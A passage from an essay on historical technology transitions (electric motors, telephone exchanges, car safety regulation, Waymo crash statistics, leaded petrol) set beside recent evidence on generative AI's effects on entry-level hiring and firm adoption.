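A rival explanation gives more weight to management. Devine discusses the historian Alfred Chandler's argument that large firms run by salaried managers matured at this time. Within about five years in the early 1920s, Henry Ford cut the time between mining ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4 days. National totals can hardly separate the effects of good management from those of electric motors, since the same firms often had both.

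Data on individual plants give better evidence of whether electrification raised productivity. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron collected records of North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and found that those who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. Average wages also rose, although the effects on workers were mixed. Better-run plants may have electrified first, but the study still makes it harder to argue that the gains came from something else that happened at the same time.

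Other economists doubt that electrification and computing have much in common. David answered them in a later paper with further evidence for the parallel. The history supports a fairly narrow lesson, that a motor was worth little until someone rebuilt the factory around it. The forty-year delay is not a standard that can be applied to the next technology, because it depended on the age of the buildings, the price of power and the supply of labour, all of which could have been different.

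### The telephone operators

Early in the twentieth century, telephone callers told an operator which line they wanted, and she connected the call by plugging a cord into a switchboard. Mechanical exchanges let callers dial the number instead. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed these exchanges in over half of the American network, one of the largest investments in automation in modern history.

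AT&T automated its exchanges in different cities at different dates, and Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to measure the effect on young women's work. A national event such as the Depression affected cities with and without the new exchanges, so if work for young women changed only in the cities that had just converted, the exchanges were the likely reason. This comparison is much stronger than inferring the consequences from the national fall in the number of operators, although AT&T chose the order of conversion and the early cities may have differed from the late ones.

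The study combined the conversion dates with census records for the whole US population to examine two groups of women. The first was young women who reached working age after their city had converted. Most of the operator jobs were gone, yet these women were as likely to be employed as they would have been without the conversion. Moderately skilled clerical jobs and less skilled service jobs, some of them new kinds of work, had grown enough to make up the difference.

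The other group was the women already working as operators when the machines arrived. Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in successive censuses, which is difficult because so many changed their surnames on marriage, so they used a new method that draws on genealogical records. They found that ten years later these women were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working than they would otherwise have been.

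So an economy can adjust while the people it displaces do not fully recover. A city's employment can recover because newcomers take new jobs, even if no former operator finds work as good as the work she lost. Anyone who had looked only at total employment, or only at the next generation, would have concluded that the change did little harm. Short objected to Wildavsky that a favourable sum of benefits and harms does not show who gets which, and this objection applies to the operators.

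### Why AT&T took so long, and what might have helped

Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began converting to it only in the late 1910s and finished nearly a century after the invention. Operators had at some point made up more than half of the company's workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the delay to the connections between the operators' work of switching calls and nearly everything else the company did. Customers with a mechanical exchange, for example, needed telephones with dials and numbers they could dial without help. AT&T's existing procedures made conversion difficult, much as overhead shafts had made it difficult for factory owners to adopt electricity.

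The slow conversion of telephone exchanges was probably gentle for the country as a whole, since the losses came city by city over decades. But each operator was affected when her own exchange converted, and the slow pace elsewhere did little to reduce her loss.

We can only infer which policies could have helped the displaced operators. AT&T planned its conversions, so it could have given long notice and stopped hiring permanent operators well beforehand, letting ordinary departures shrink the workforce. Retraining for office work would have prepared operators for a growing field. Some of the women ended up in lower-paid occupations, and wage insurance, which temporarily pays part of the gap between an old wage and a new, lower one, would have suited them best. Those who could not find work would have needed unemployment benefit or, if they were older, an early pension. A levy on AT&T, or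 severance pay, would have made the company bear some of the cost, since it gained from the machines.

All these measures count as adaptation because they don't interfere with the technology or its spread. Wage insurance has an advantage over retraining because it doesn't require anyone to predict which occupations will grow. Such predictions are easy to get wrong. In 1920, an adviser might well have recommended telephone work to a young woman looking for a steady job, though automatic exchanges later displaced many operators.

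### Young workers and AI in the United States

Economists did not measure what happened to the operators until some eighty years later, but they are trying to measure AI's effects on workers within months. The most detailed attempt is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sort occupations into five equal groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far a language model could carry out or speed up the tasks in each job.

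Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign here of mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

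Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young workers for exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist their own work. This pattern is the best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or the end of a pandemic hiring boom would not obviously produce it.

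Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly call their results descriptive. Young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth. Once they allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to about 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education may explain the difference independently of AI, perhaps because demand for new graduates weakened for some other reason. Or AI may be holding back employment in occupations with many graduates, since language models are good at the sort of knowledge that colleges teach. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

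Exposed and less exposed occupations were also diverging in some respects before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is wider in ADP's data than in national surveys. The sample overrepresents large firms and, by construction, includes only firms that survived. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in a companion article, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that their estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved the data. They now update the main results monthly on a public dashboard, so it should become clear fairly soon whether the gap is still growing.

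### France and Canada

In France, as in the United States, the change appears in who gets hired before it appears in how many people work. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, compared occupations by how easily generative AI can perform or assist their tasks. Since the end of 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in occupations where AI can do this more easily. Terminations of contracts have also fallen, and firms that report using AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment.

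The French press supplied some numbers. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. A second article, Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), reports a 28% drop in junior hiring for office jobs and points out that the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can do. That overlap is a problem for anyone interpreting the figures. If employers have cooled on remote work, or on training juniors remotely, exposed occupations would suffer even without AI. (The American gap survives an adjustment for remote work, which is somewhat reassuring.)

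A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring in Canada, as MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports. AI may still have had a small effect, which a general slump in hiring could easily hide, but the finding makes it harder to assume that AI is behind every fall in youth hiring elsewhere.

The studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some American and French occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) mentions other American and British studies with similar results for young workers, beginning in 2022. That timing casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because ChatGPT was not released until 30 November that year. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects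 on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It also notes that the first redundancies attributed to AI are mainly in finance and IT, and that firms sometimes use AI as a pretext for redundancies with other causes.

AT&T converted some cities years before others, so the telephone study could compare women affected by the machines with women who were not yet affected. Research on language models lacks such a comparison group because ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once. Researchers have to compare occupations instead, and occupations differ in many ways besides whether a language model can do the work.

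### A different group of losers

In the telephone exchanges, the operators already working there suffered, while the young women who came after them found other work. If the American and French results do reflect AI, it has instead reduced openings for people trying to enter the affected occupations, while experienced workers in those occupations have so far kept their jobs.

This matters for policy because severance pay, wage insurance and most unemployment benefits help only people who had a job to lose, not graduates who can't find a first one. Subsidies for first jobs or paid apprenticeships would address this gap more directly, though they could waste a lot of money on hiring that would have happened anyway. Research on who could adapt is at an early stage. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work by Manning and Aguirre, who estimate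 which groups and places would adjust most easily if they lost jobs to AI.

Employers may also be worse off later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can write down more readily than knowledge they gain through practice, which would explain why experienced workers are doing better. People get that practice in junior jobs, so a firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but may have trouble finding experienced staff in ten years, unless AI can do their work by then.

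### Is AI spreading faster than electricity did?

By one measure, generative AI is spreading much faster than electric motors did. Motors took 36 years from their first use in a factory to supply half of factory power. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that two-thirds of French firms in a Banque de France survey were using generative AI a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. The survey covered some 7,000 firms with 20 or more employees and ran from late February to early April 2026. Use ranged from 64% among firms with 20 to 49 employees to over 80% among those with 500 or more. Individuals have also adopted it quickly. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026) reports that about a third of people in the European Union used generative AI tools in 2025, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that nearly half of American workers use them.

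These figures overstate AI adoption relative to electricity, however, because a survey counts a firm as a user even if it is only experimenting, whereas the share of horsepower measured how much of the work electricity did. The French firms used AI mainly in support functions, and the survey left out shops and wholesalers. Only 31% of the users, or about a fifth of all the firms surveyed, said they had already seen productivity gains. A few months later, the French Treasury called adoption by firms "modest". Many firms seem to be fitting AI into their existing ways of working, much as the Taftville mill used electricity to drive its old shafts.

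Software avoids some of the obstacles that slowed electricity's adoption. A firm can use AI on the computers it already owns, without waiting for a new building, and a better model can reach every customer on the day of its release. The firm may still have to change who does what, who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes. AT&T's history suggests that such reorganisation can take longer than building the machine. Some scholars go further and argue that institutions will determine how quickly AI has effects, whatever the technology can do. The adoption data are too recent to test that. Genre and Parpais conclude that the main challenge is now less adopting AI than turning it into lasting improvements in organisation and performance. Crocker made much the same point about electricity to factory owners in 1901.

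Firms disagree about how AI will affect jobs. Those in the French survey expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. In a separate survey of the euro area, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms using AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth than other firms. Growing firms may be more willing to invest in AI, so the second result is weak evidence that AI creates jobs.

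AI may already be affecting workers sooner than these earlier technologies did. Large productivity gains in factories came decades after the first motors, and AT&T's operators kept their jobs for some thirty years after the invention that could replace them. If AI caused even part of the fall in entry-level hiring, it affected workers in less than four years, when most French firms using it had not yet noticed any gain.

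## Cars: a century of falling death rates and late regulation

Electric motors took decades to raise output, but cars began killing people almost as soon as they reached the roads. These deaths were easy to see, unlike the harm from the lead that refiners later added to petrol. Yet Congress did not pass a general law on the safety of car design until 1966, when more than 50,000 Americans a year were dying in crashes. By then, the death rate per mile driven had fallen by more than three quarters since 1921.

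### Deaths per mile and total deaths

The table shows selected years from *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a series compiled by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). The last row comes from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety.

| Year | Deaths | Billion miles driven | Deaths per 100 million miles |
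|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.08 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 206 | 15.12 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 270 | 14.00 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 458 | 7.24 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 737 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 1,527 | 3.35 |
| 1992 | 39,250 | 2,247 | 1.75 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 3,132 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |
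| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | about 3,330 | 1.10 |

Between 1921 and 1966, the US road death rate per mile fell, but annual deaths nearly quadrupled because people drove much more. In 1921, Americans drove 55 billion miles and 13,253 people died, or about 24 deaths per 100 million miles. By 1966, the rate had fallen by a factor of 4.4, to 5.5, but Americans drove 16.8 times as many miles. At the 1921 rate, about 223,000 people would have died in 1966.

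The death rate per mile measures how risky a trip is, but it can make a country look safer just because people there drive more. Deaths per head of population better measure the burden on society. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, which counts deaths more broadly than the government does, reports a peak of 30.8 deaths per 100,000 people in 1937 and a rate of 13.4 in 2023. That is a fall of 56%, while the government's rate per mile fell by about 90% over the same years.

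Progress then stalled. The death rate was 1.11 per 100 million miles in 2010 and still 1.19 in 2024, after a jump during the pandemic. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half*, a press release of November 2026, estimates a lower rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, with 16,750 deaths. But first-half rates tend to be lower than full-year rates, because the rate usually rises in the summer and autumn.

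### Licences, signals and the blame on drivers

Much of the early adaptation concerned roads and the people using them. Massachusetts and Missouri introduced driving licences in 1903, but South Dakota had none until 1954. Cleveland installed an electric traffic signal in 1914. Engineers painted centre lines, banked curves and eventually built divided highways to keep opposing traffic apart. In the 1920s a national conference under Herbert Hoover, then Commerce Secretary, drafted model traffic rules so that each state would not have to write its own.

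Cities also changed the rules for people on foot. Peter Norton's history *Fighting Traffic* describes how motor clubs and car dealers popularised the word "jaywalker", and how streets that pedestrians had used freely became places for cars. In 1923 some 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to restrict cars instead, through an ordinance requiring a mechanical governor on every car to hold it to 25 miles per hour within the city. This would have been a clear example of a capability-modifying intervention. Dealers campaigned hard against the ordinance and voters rejected it. About 200,000 Americans died in crashes during the 1920s, and in the cities most of the dead were pedestrians, many of them children.

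For the next forty years, safety campaigners mostly blamed crashes on bad drivers. The usual evidence encouraged this view, because police officers wrote most crash reports, and an officer looking for someone who broke the law will usually find a driver who did. Drivers do make the mistakes that lead to most crashes, but those mistakes don't explain why some people survive a crash and others die.

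Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a mid-air collision while training as a pilot in the First World War, spent years studying why some people survive violent impacts. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the body can withstand very large forces if they are spread out. A research programme at Cornell University then collected reports of car injuries and found that people were thrown out when doors burst open, and that steering columns crushed drivers' chests. Ford advertised stronger door latches, padding and optional seat belts in 1956, but Chevrolet outsold it that year, and the industry concluded that safety did not sell cars.

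### Haddon, Nader and the laws of 1966

William Haddon, a physician at New York State's health department, studied crash injuries the way an epidemiologist studies a disease. He separated what happens before, during and after a crash, and later looked at the person, the vehicle and the surroundings in each phase. The entries below are typical examples.

| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
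| Before | Sobriety, training | Brakes, headlights | Signals, clear sight lines |
| During | Wearing a seat belt | Airbags, padded interior | Guard rails, poles that break away |
| After | Ability to withstand injury | A fuel tank that does not leak | Ambulances, a nearby hospital |

Blaming the driver directs all the effort to the top left cell of Haddon's matrix. Haddon argued that a society can reduce deaths by acting in any of the nine cells, including those unrelated to the cause of the crash. His phases resemble the avoidance, defence and remedy that Bernardi and colleagues later distinguished for AI.

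Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, made the case against car makers to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). Its most famous charge, in the opening chapter, was that General Motors sold the Chevrolet Corvair with a rear suspension that could make drivers lose control. Much of the rest concerned the "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of the car. General Motors hired detectives to look into Nader's private life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing, which gave the book enormous publicity. In 1972 a NHTSA study found that the early Corvair handled about as well as comparable cars. The book's argument about car interiors had stronger support, from two decades of injury research.

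Congress passed two laws in September 1966. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required the federal government to set minimum standards for new cars and manufacturers to notify owners of defects. The Highway Safety Act pressed the states to run safety programmes, including better crash records. Haddon became head of the new safety agency. Like the pressure test for steamboat boilers, the standards were supposed to specify how a part must perform and let the manufacturer decide how to build it. The first standards, most of which applied to cars built from January 1968, covered seat belts, steering columns that give way under impact, and brakes that still work after one circuit fails.

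Federal officials had been regulating car design for nearly a decade before they had a consistent record of every fatal crash. The government began an annual census of road deaths in 1975, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. The census records the type of crash, vehicle and road, and the characteristics of the driver.

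### How many lives the technology saved

In *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, a report for NHTSA, Kahane (2015) estimated that these technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of them, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

In Kahane's method, statisticians first compare deaths in vehicles with and without a device to estimate how effective it is. They then use the actual number of deaths to calculate how many more people would have died if no vehicle had carried any of the devices. The total includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before any rule required it, and improvements that no rule ever required (Federal Register, 2015). It is therefore an estimate of the lives saved by the technology, only some of which can be attributed to regulation.

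Safety devices leave much of the fall in death rates unexplained. In 2012, 33,782 people died on American roads, and by Kahane's estimate the devices saved another 27,621 lives. Without them, the rate would have been about 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles, still far below the 5.5 of 1966. Safer roads, quicker emergency care and less drunk driving probably account for much of the remaining difference.

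The benefits arrived slowly, because cars stay on the road for a decade or more and belts protect only the people who wear them. An earlier NHTSA estimate by the same methods put the number of lives saved through 2002 at 328,551, so nearly half of the total were saved in the last ten of the 53 years. Federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968, but no state required adults to wear them until New York did in 1984. Belt use had reached 86% by 2012.

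### Did drivers cancel out the gains?

Kahane's calculation assumes the same crashes would have happened in cars without belts. If people drive faster because they feel safer, some of those crashes happened only because the cars had belts, and the estimate is too high. The economist Sam Peltzman had made a stronger version of this argument forty years earlier in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975).

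Engineering studies at the time implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without the compulsory devices. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the death rate from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers, and projected the rate past 1966. Actual deaths were close to the projection, as if regulation had made no difference. Occupant deaths seemed lower than expected, but pedestrian deaths and non-fatal crashes seemed higher. Peltzman inferred that drivers had offset nearly all of the extra safety by driving faster or less carefully.

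The long series makes this somewhat plausible at first. Deaths per mile fell by about 3.2% a year on average in the 45 years before 1966 and by about 3.5% a year in the 45 years after. But the rate had risen by 12% between 1961 and 1966, and it then fell by 41% in ten years. Part of that fall coincided with the fuel shortage of 1973–74 and the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour that followed. The law's effect therefore depends on what would have happened to the rate without it, and a model fitted to only nineteen years of data cannot settle that. The study of the 1852 steamboat law has the same weakness.

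Later researchers mostly found that more careless driving offset only part of the benefit of safety regulation, or none of it. In a 1984 paper that used more years of data, Robert Crandall and John Graham concluded that regulation had substantially reduced deaths among occupants but had somewhat increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav could make a better comparison because states had adopted seat belt laws at different times. They found that belt use reduced total deaths, although by much less than NHTSA assumed, and found no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless.

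Antilock brakes support Peltzman's argument better. In a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s, cabs with antilock brakes crashed about as often as cabs without them, and the drivers who had them took corners more sharply. Drivers may respond more to antilock brakes than to a collapsible steering column because they can feel better brakes on every trip but notice the column only in a crash. On this evidence, Peltzman was right that drivers change their behaviour in response to safety measures, but wrong that this cancels out the benefit. Even a partial offset can be unfair if drivers get the protection and pedestrians bear the added risk.

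### Why Sweden improved faster

Cars sold in Sweden and the United States have had broadly similar safety equipment for decades, so comparing the two countries helps to show how much depends on policy. In 1997, when the Swedish parliament adopted the Vision Zero policy, 541 people died on Swedish roads. In 2019 the number was 221, a fall of 59%. American road deaths fell by 13% over the same period. Traffic grew in both countries, so deaths per mile fell further, by 33% in the United States and by more than 59% in Sweden.

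Vision Zero holds road designers and operators responsible for deaths, along with road users. Designers must assume that drivers will make mistakes, and build roads where those mistakes are not fatal. Sweden rebuilt many ordinary main roads with three lanes, with the middle lane alternating between directions for overtaking and a cable barrier separating opposing traffic. Deaths on these roads fell by roughly three quarters. Sweden also installed speed cameras, lowered speed limits in many towns, and kept its drink-driving limit at a quarter of that in most American states.

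Sweden is an imperfect control because Americans drive far more and buy more large pickups and SUVs, which are more dangerous to pedestrians. But vehicle size and speed limits are partly matters of policy. Cable barriers are also simple, and American engineers have long known how to install them, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the gap.

### Self-driving cars: permits by stage

California has treated self-driving cars differently from how states treated the first cars. A company needs one permit to test with a human safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer its cars to the public. A separate state commission decides whether it may charge passengers. Utah is now trying a similar approach with AI prescriptions, loosening oversight in stages.

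Officials are supposed to use crash reports to decide whether a company should move up or down a stage. Since 2014, California has required companies testing driverless cars to report every crash that causes injury or any property damage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). NHTSA introduced a similar requirement nationwide in 2021 with its Standing General Order. The order is an evidence-seeking policy, much like the British act of 1882 that made owners report boiler explosions.

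In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and for public service. It called the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, saying that the company had at first shown officials video only up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

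Because the permits came in stages, the state could withdraw Cruise's permission quickly without shutting down its competitors. But the case also shows how much such a system relies on companies to report their own failures truthfully.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

As with steamboat explosions, a count of crashes means little without the miles travelled. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore ranks incident reports below distance-adjusted studies as evidence of relative safety. Yet no national rule requires companies to report their mileage. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and is the only company whose crash rate outsiders can calculate.

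Even with the mileage, companies' crash reports cannot be compared directly with those for human drivers. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, whereas the federal order required companies to report any physical contact until it was changed in June 2025. To correct for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every crash from July 2021 to December 2024 for *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then to 736 by removing those on private land, those under manual control and those that were not really crashes. Ignoring the cost of the car's expensive sensors, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same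 places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

In its own comparison, Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for unreported ones. The comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (3 instead of an expected 58 or so). At intersections they had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404, a reduction of 96%. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes.

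A company's assessment of its own product deserves suspicion, but this one uses crash reports that Waymo must file by law, and others can repeat the calculation. Critics have raised some reasonable points about both comparisons:

- **Empty cars.** The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to injure. Crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent, however, and Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not the car is occupied.
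- **Newer cars.** Waymo's fleet is more modern than the average car. An insurance study that Waymo cites found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally, and still 90% fewer than for those in recent models.
- **Easier conditions.** Both comparisons leave out freeways, and Waymo's cities have hardly any snow. The results may not carry over to either.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans" as an example of defending the status quo for its own sake. The evidence supports this safety claim for Waymo on city streets, but not yet for self-driving cars in general. Other companies do not publish the mileage needed to check it, and those with poor safety records have the least reason to start.

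### How many miles a death rate needs

None of these figures is a death rate. Waymo acknowledges that 271 million miles is not enough to compare death rates. Even average human drivers rarely kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated the distances needed for such comparisons in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, using an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a self-driving car has this same rate, *r*, the chance that it completes *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). Showing with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers takes enough miles without a death to bring this chance down to 5%, which happens when *rn* is about 3. Dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

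That distance is enough only if nobody dies. After a single death, even one that was another driver's fault, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, but by chance they would cause one or none about a fifth of the time.

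Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a car that is 20% safer than human drivers. Over that distance, we would expect about 55 deaths at the human rate and 44 at the lower rate. A count of 44 can easily vary by six or seven in either direction, so a gap of 11 is barely large enough to rule out chance. A much larger improvement can be shown in fewer miles, which is why Waymo's results for serious injuries are already convincing.

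Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving them before release, and that the rules will have to adapt as evidence comes in. Waymo regularly changes its software and pools the miles from all versions, because each version alone has too few. Even when it has enough miles to estimate a death rate, many of them will have come from software that is no longer on the road.

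## Leaded petrol: when waiting for proof caused lasting harm

The harm from lead in car exhaust was much harder to notice than deaths from car crashes. Most children who absorbed the lead never looked ill, though many would score a few points lower on an intelligence test years later. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, but the government did not start measuring lead in a national sample of Americans' blood until 1976. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, puts the lead burned in American petrol between 1926 and 1985 at more than 6 million tons.

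### A known poison in a new fuel

An engine "knocks" when part of its fuel burns too abruptly. Knocking limits how tightly an engine can compress the fuel, and tighter compression gets more work out of each gallon. On 9 December 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried a fuel containing tetraethyl lead, and the engine immediately ran more quietly and with more power, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*. Alcohols also prevented knocking, but tetraethyl lead worked at about one part in 1,300 parts of ordinary petrol.

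Physicians already knew that lead poisoned painters and printers. Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* that the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. One official wanted experiments, but a laboratory director objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on data from industry. The Surgeon General, who headed the Service, asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger. Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that nobody had done experiments, but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

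The first known victims were the men who made the additive. In late October 1924, five workers died within days at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey. Another 35 of the 49 workers there had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths across three plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol.

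The day after the fifth man died at Bayway, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that found no danger to the public from the exhaust. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and the contract gave the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, the right to approve any paper before publication. The findings might still have been correct, but outside scientists had good reason to distrust them.

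### The 1925 conference and Kehoe's rule

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought together companies, scientists, health officials and trade unionists in Washington. Ethyl had suspended sales two weeks earlier. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) record his admission that no federal law let him restrict such a product, even if it proved harmful; he could only investigate and inform the public.

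Everyone agreed that concentrated tetraethyl lead was dangerous to workers, so the argument was mainly about exhaust. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, calculated that a person on a busy street might breathe in half a milligram of lead in ten hours. This was an upper estimate, since some lead would stick in the muffler. One toxicologist had estimated that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard stressed that lead accumulates in the body. He estimated that cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year if all American petrol contained the additive, and he wanted proof that this was harmless before sales resumed.

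Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati who advised Ethyl, put the burden of proof on the critics. He promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once. Until then, he said, a product this useful should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions". The historian Alan Loeb later used the term "Kehoe rule" for the principle that a product stays on sale until somebody proves it harmful.

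Nriagu, drawing on Loeb, explains why the rule suited Ethyl either way. If leaded petrol was safe, the company was right to keep selling it. If it was harmful, proof would take a long time, and the company would profit in the meantime while the public suffered the damage. The opposite rule is also difficult to apply because, as the lead industry's defenders pointed out in the 1970s, nobody can prove that a substance is absolutely safe. One possible compromise is to allow sales while someone independent looks for harm, and the government's experts soon recommended something close to this.

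### A study of 252 men

The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven experts and insisted that only public money pay for their investigation. The committee had about seven months, and its investigators examined 252 men, mostly in and around Dayton and Cincinnati, where leaded petrol had been on sale longest. They measured lead in the men's faeces and looked for "stippled" red blood cells, whose specks can indicate that the body has absorbed lead. The examiners did not know which men had been exposed. The table gives the main results from the committee's report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, which the US Public Health Service published in 1926.

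| Group | Men | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | Some lead; stippling in 12% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | Practically the same |
| Garage and petrol workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | Slightly more lead, clearly more stippling |
| Garage and petrol workers, leaded petrol | 57 | More of both, but no detectable symptoms |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | Much more lead; stippling in over 90%; symptoms of poisoning |

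The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. It acknowledged that the exposed men had typically used leaded petrol for only about two years, that wider use might create a greater hazard, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause chronic disease in susceptible people. It therefore urged Congress to fund continued research under the Surgeon General.

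The study had two further weaknesses. It included no women or children, and the drivers in the comparison group probably breathed other cars' leaded exhaust, because leaded petrol was in general use in the area. The investigators could test whether a man absorbed more lead by using leaded petrol in his own car, but not how traffic as a whole affected everyone.

Sales resumed in June 1926, and the Public Health Service did not fund the follow-up research. It accepted Kehoe's argument that, with no evidence of immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies. The Service proposed regular blood tests only for the men who made and mixed the additive. In 1959 another of its committees let refiners increase the lead in petrol by a third, and regretted that the research recommended in 1926 had not taken place.

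### Comparison groups that had already absorbed lead

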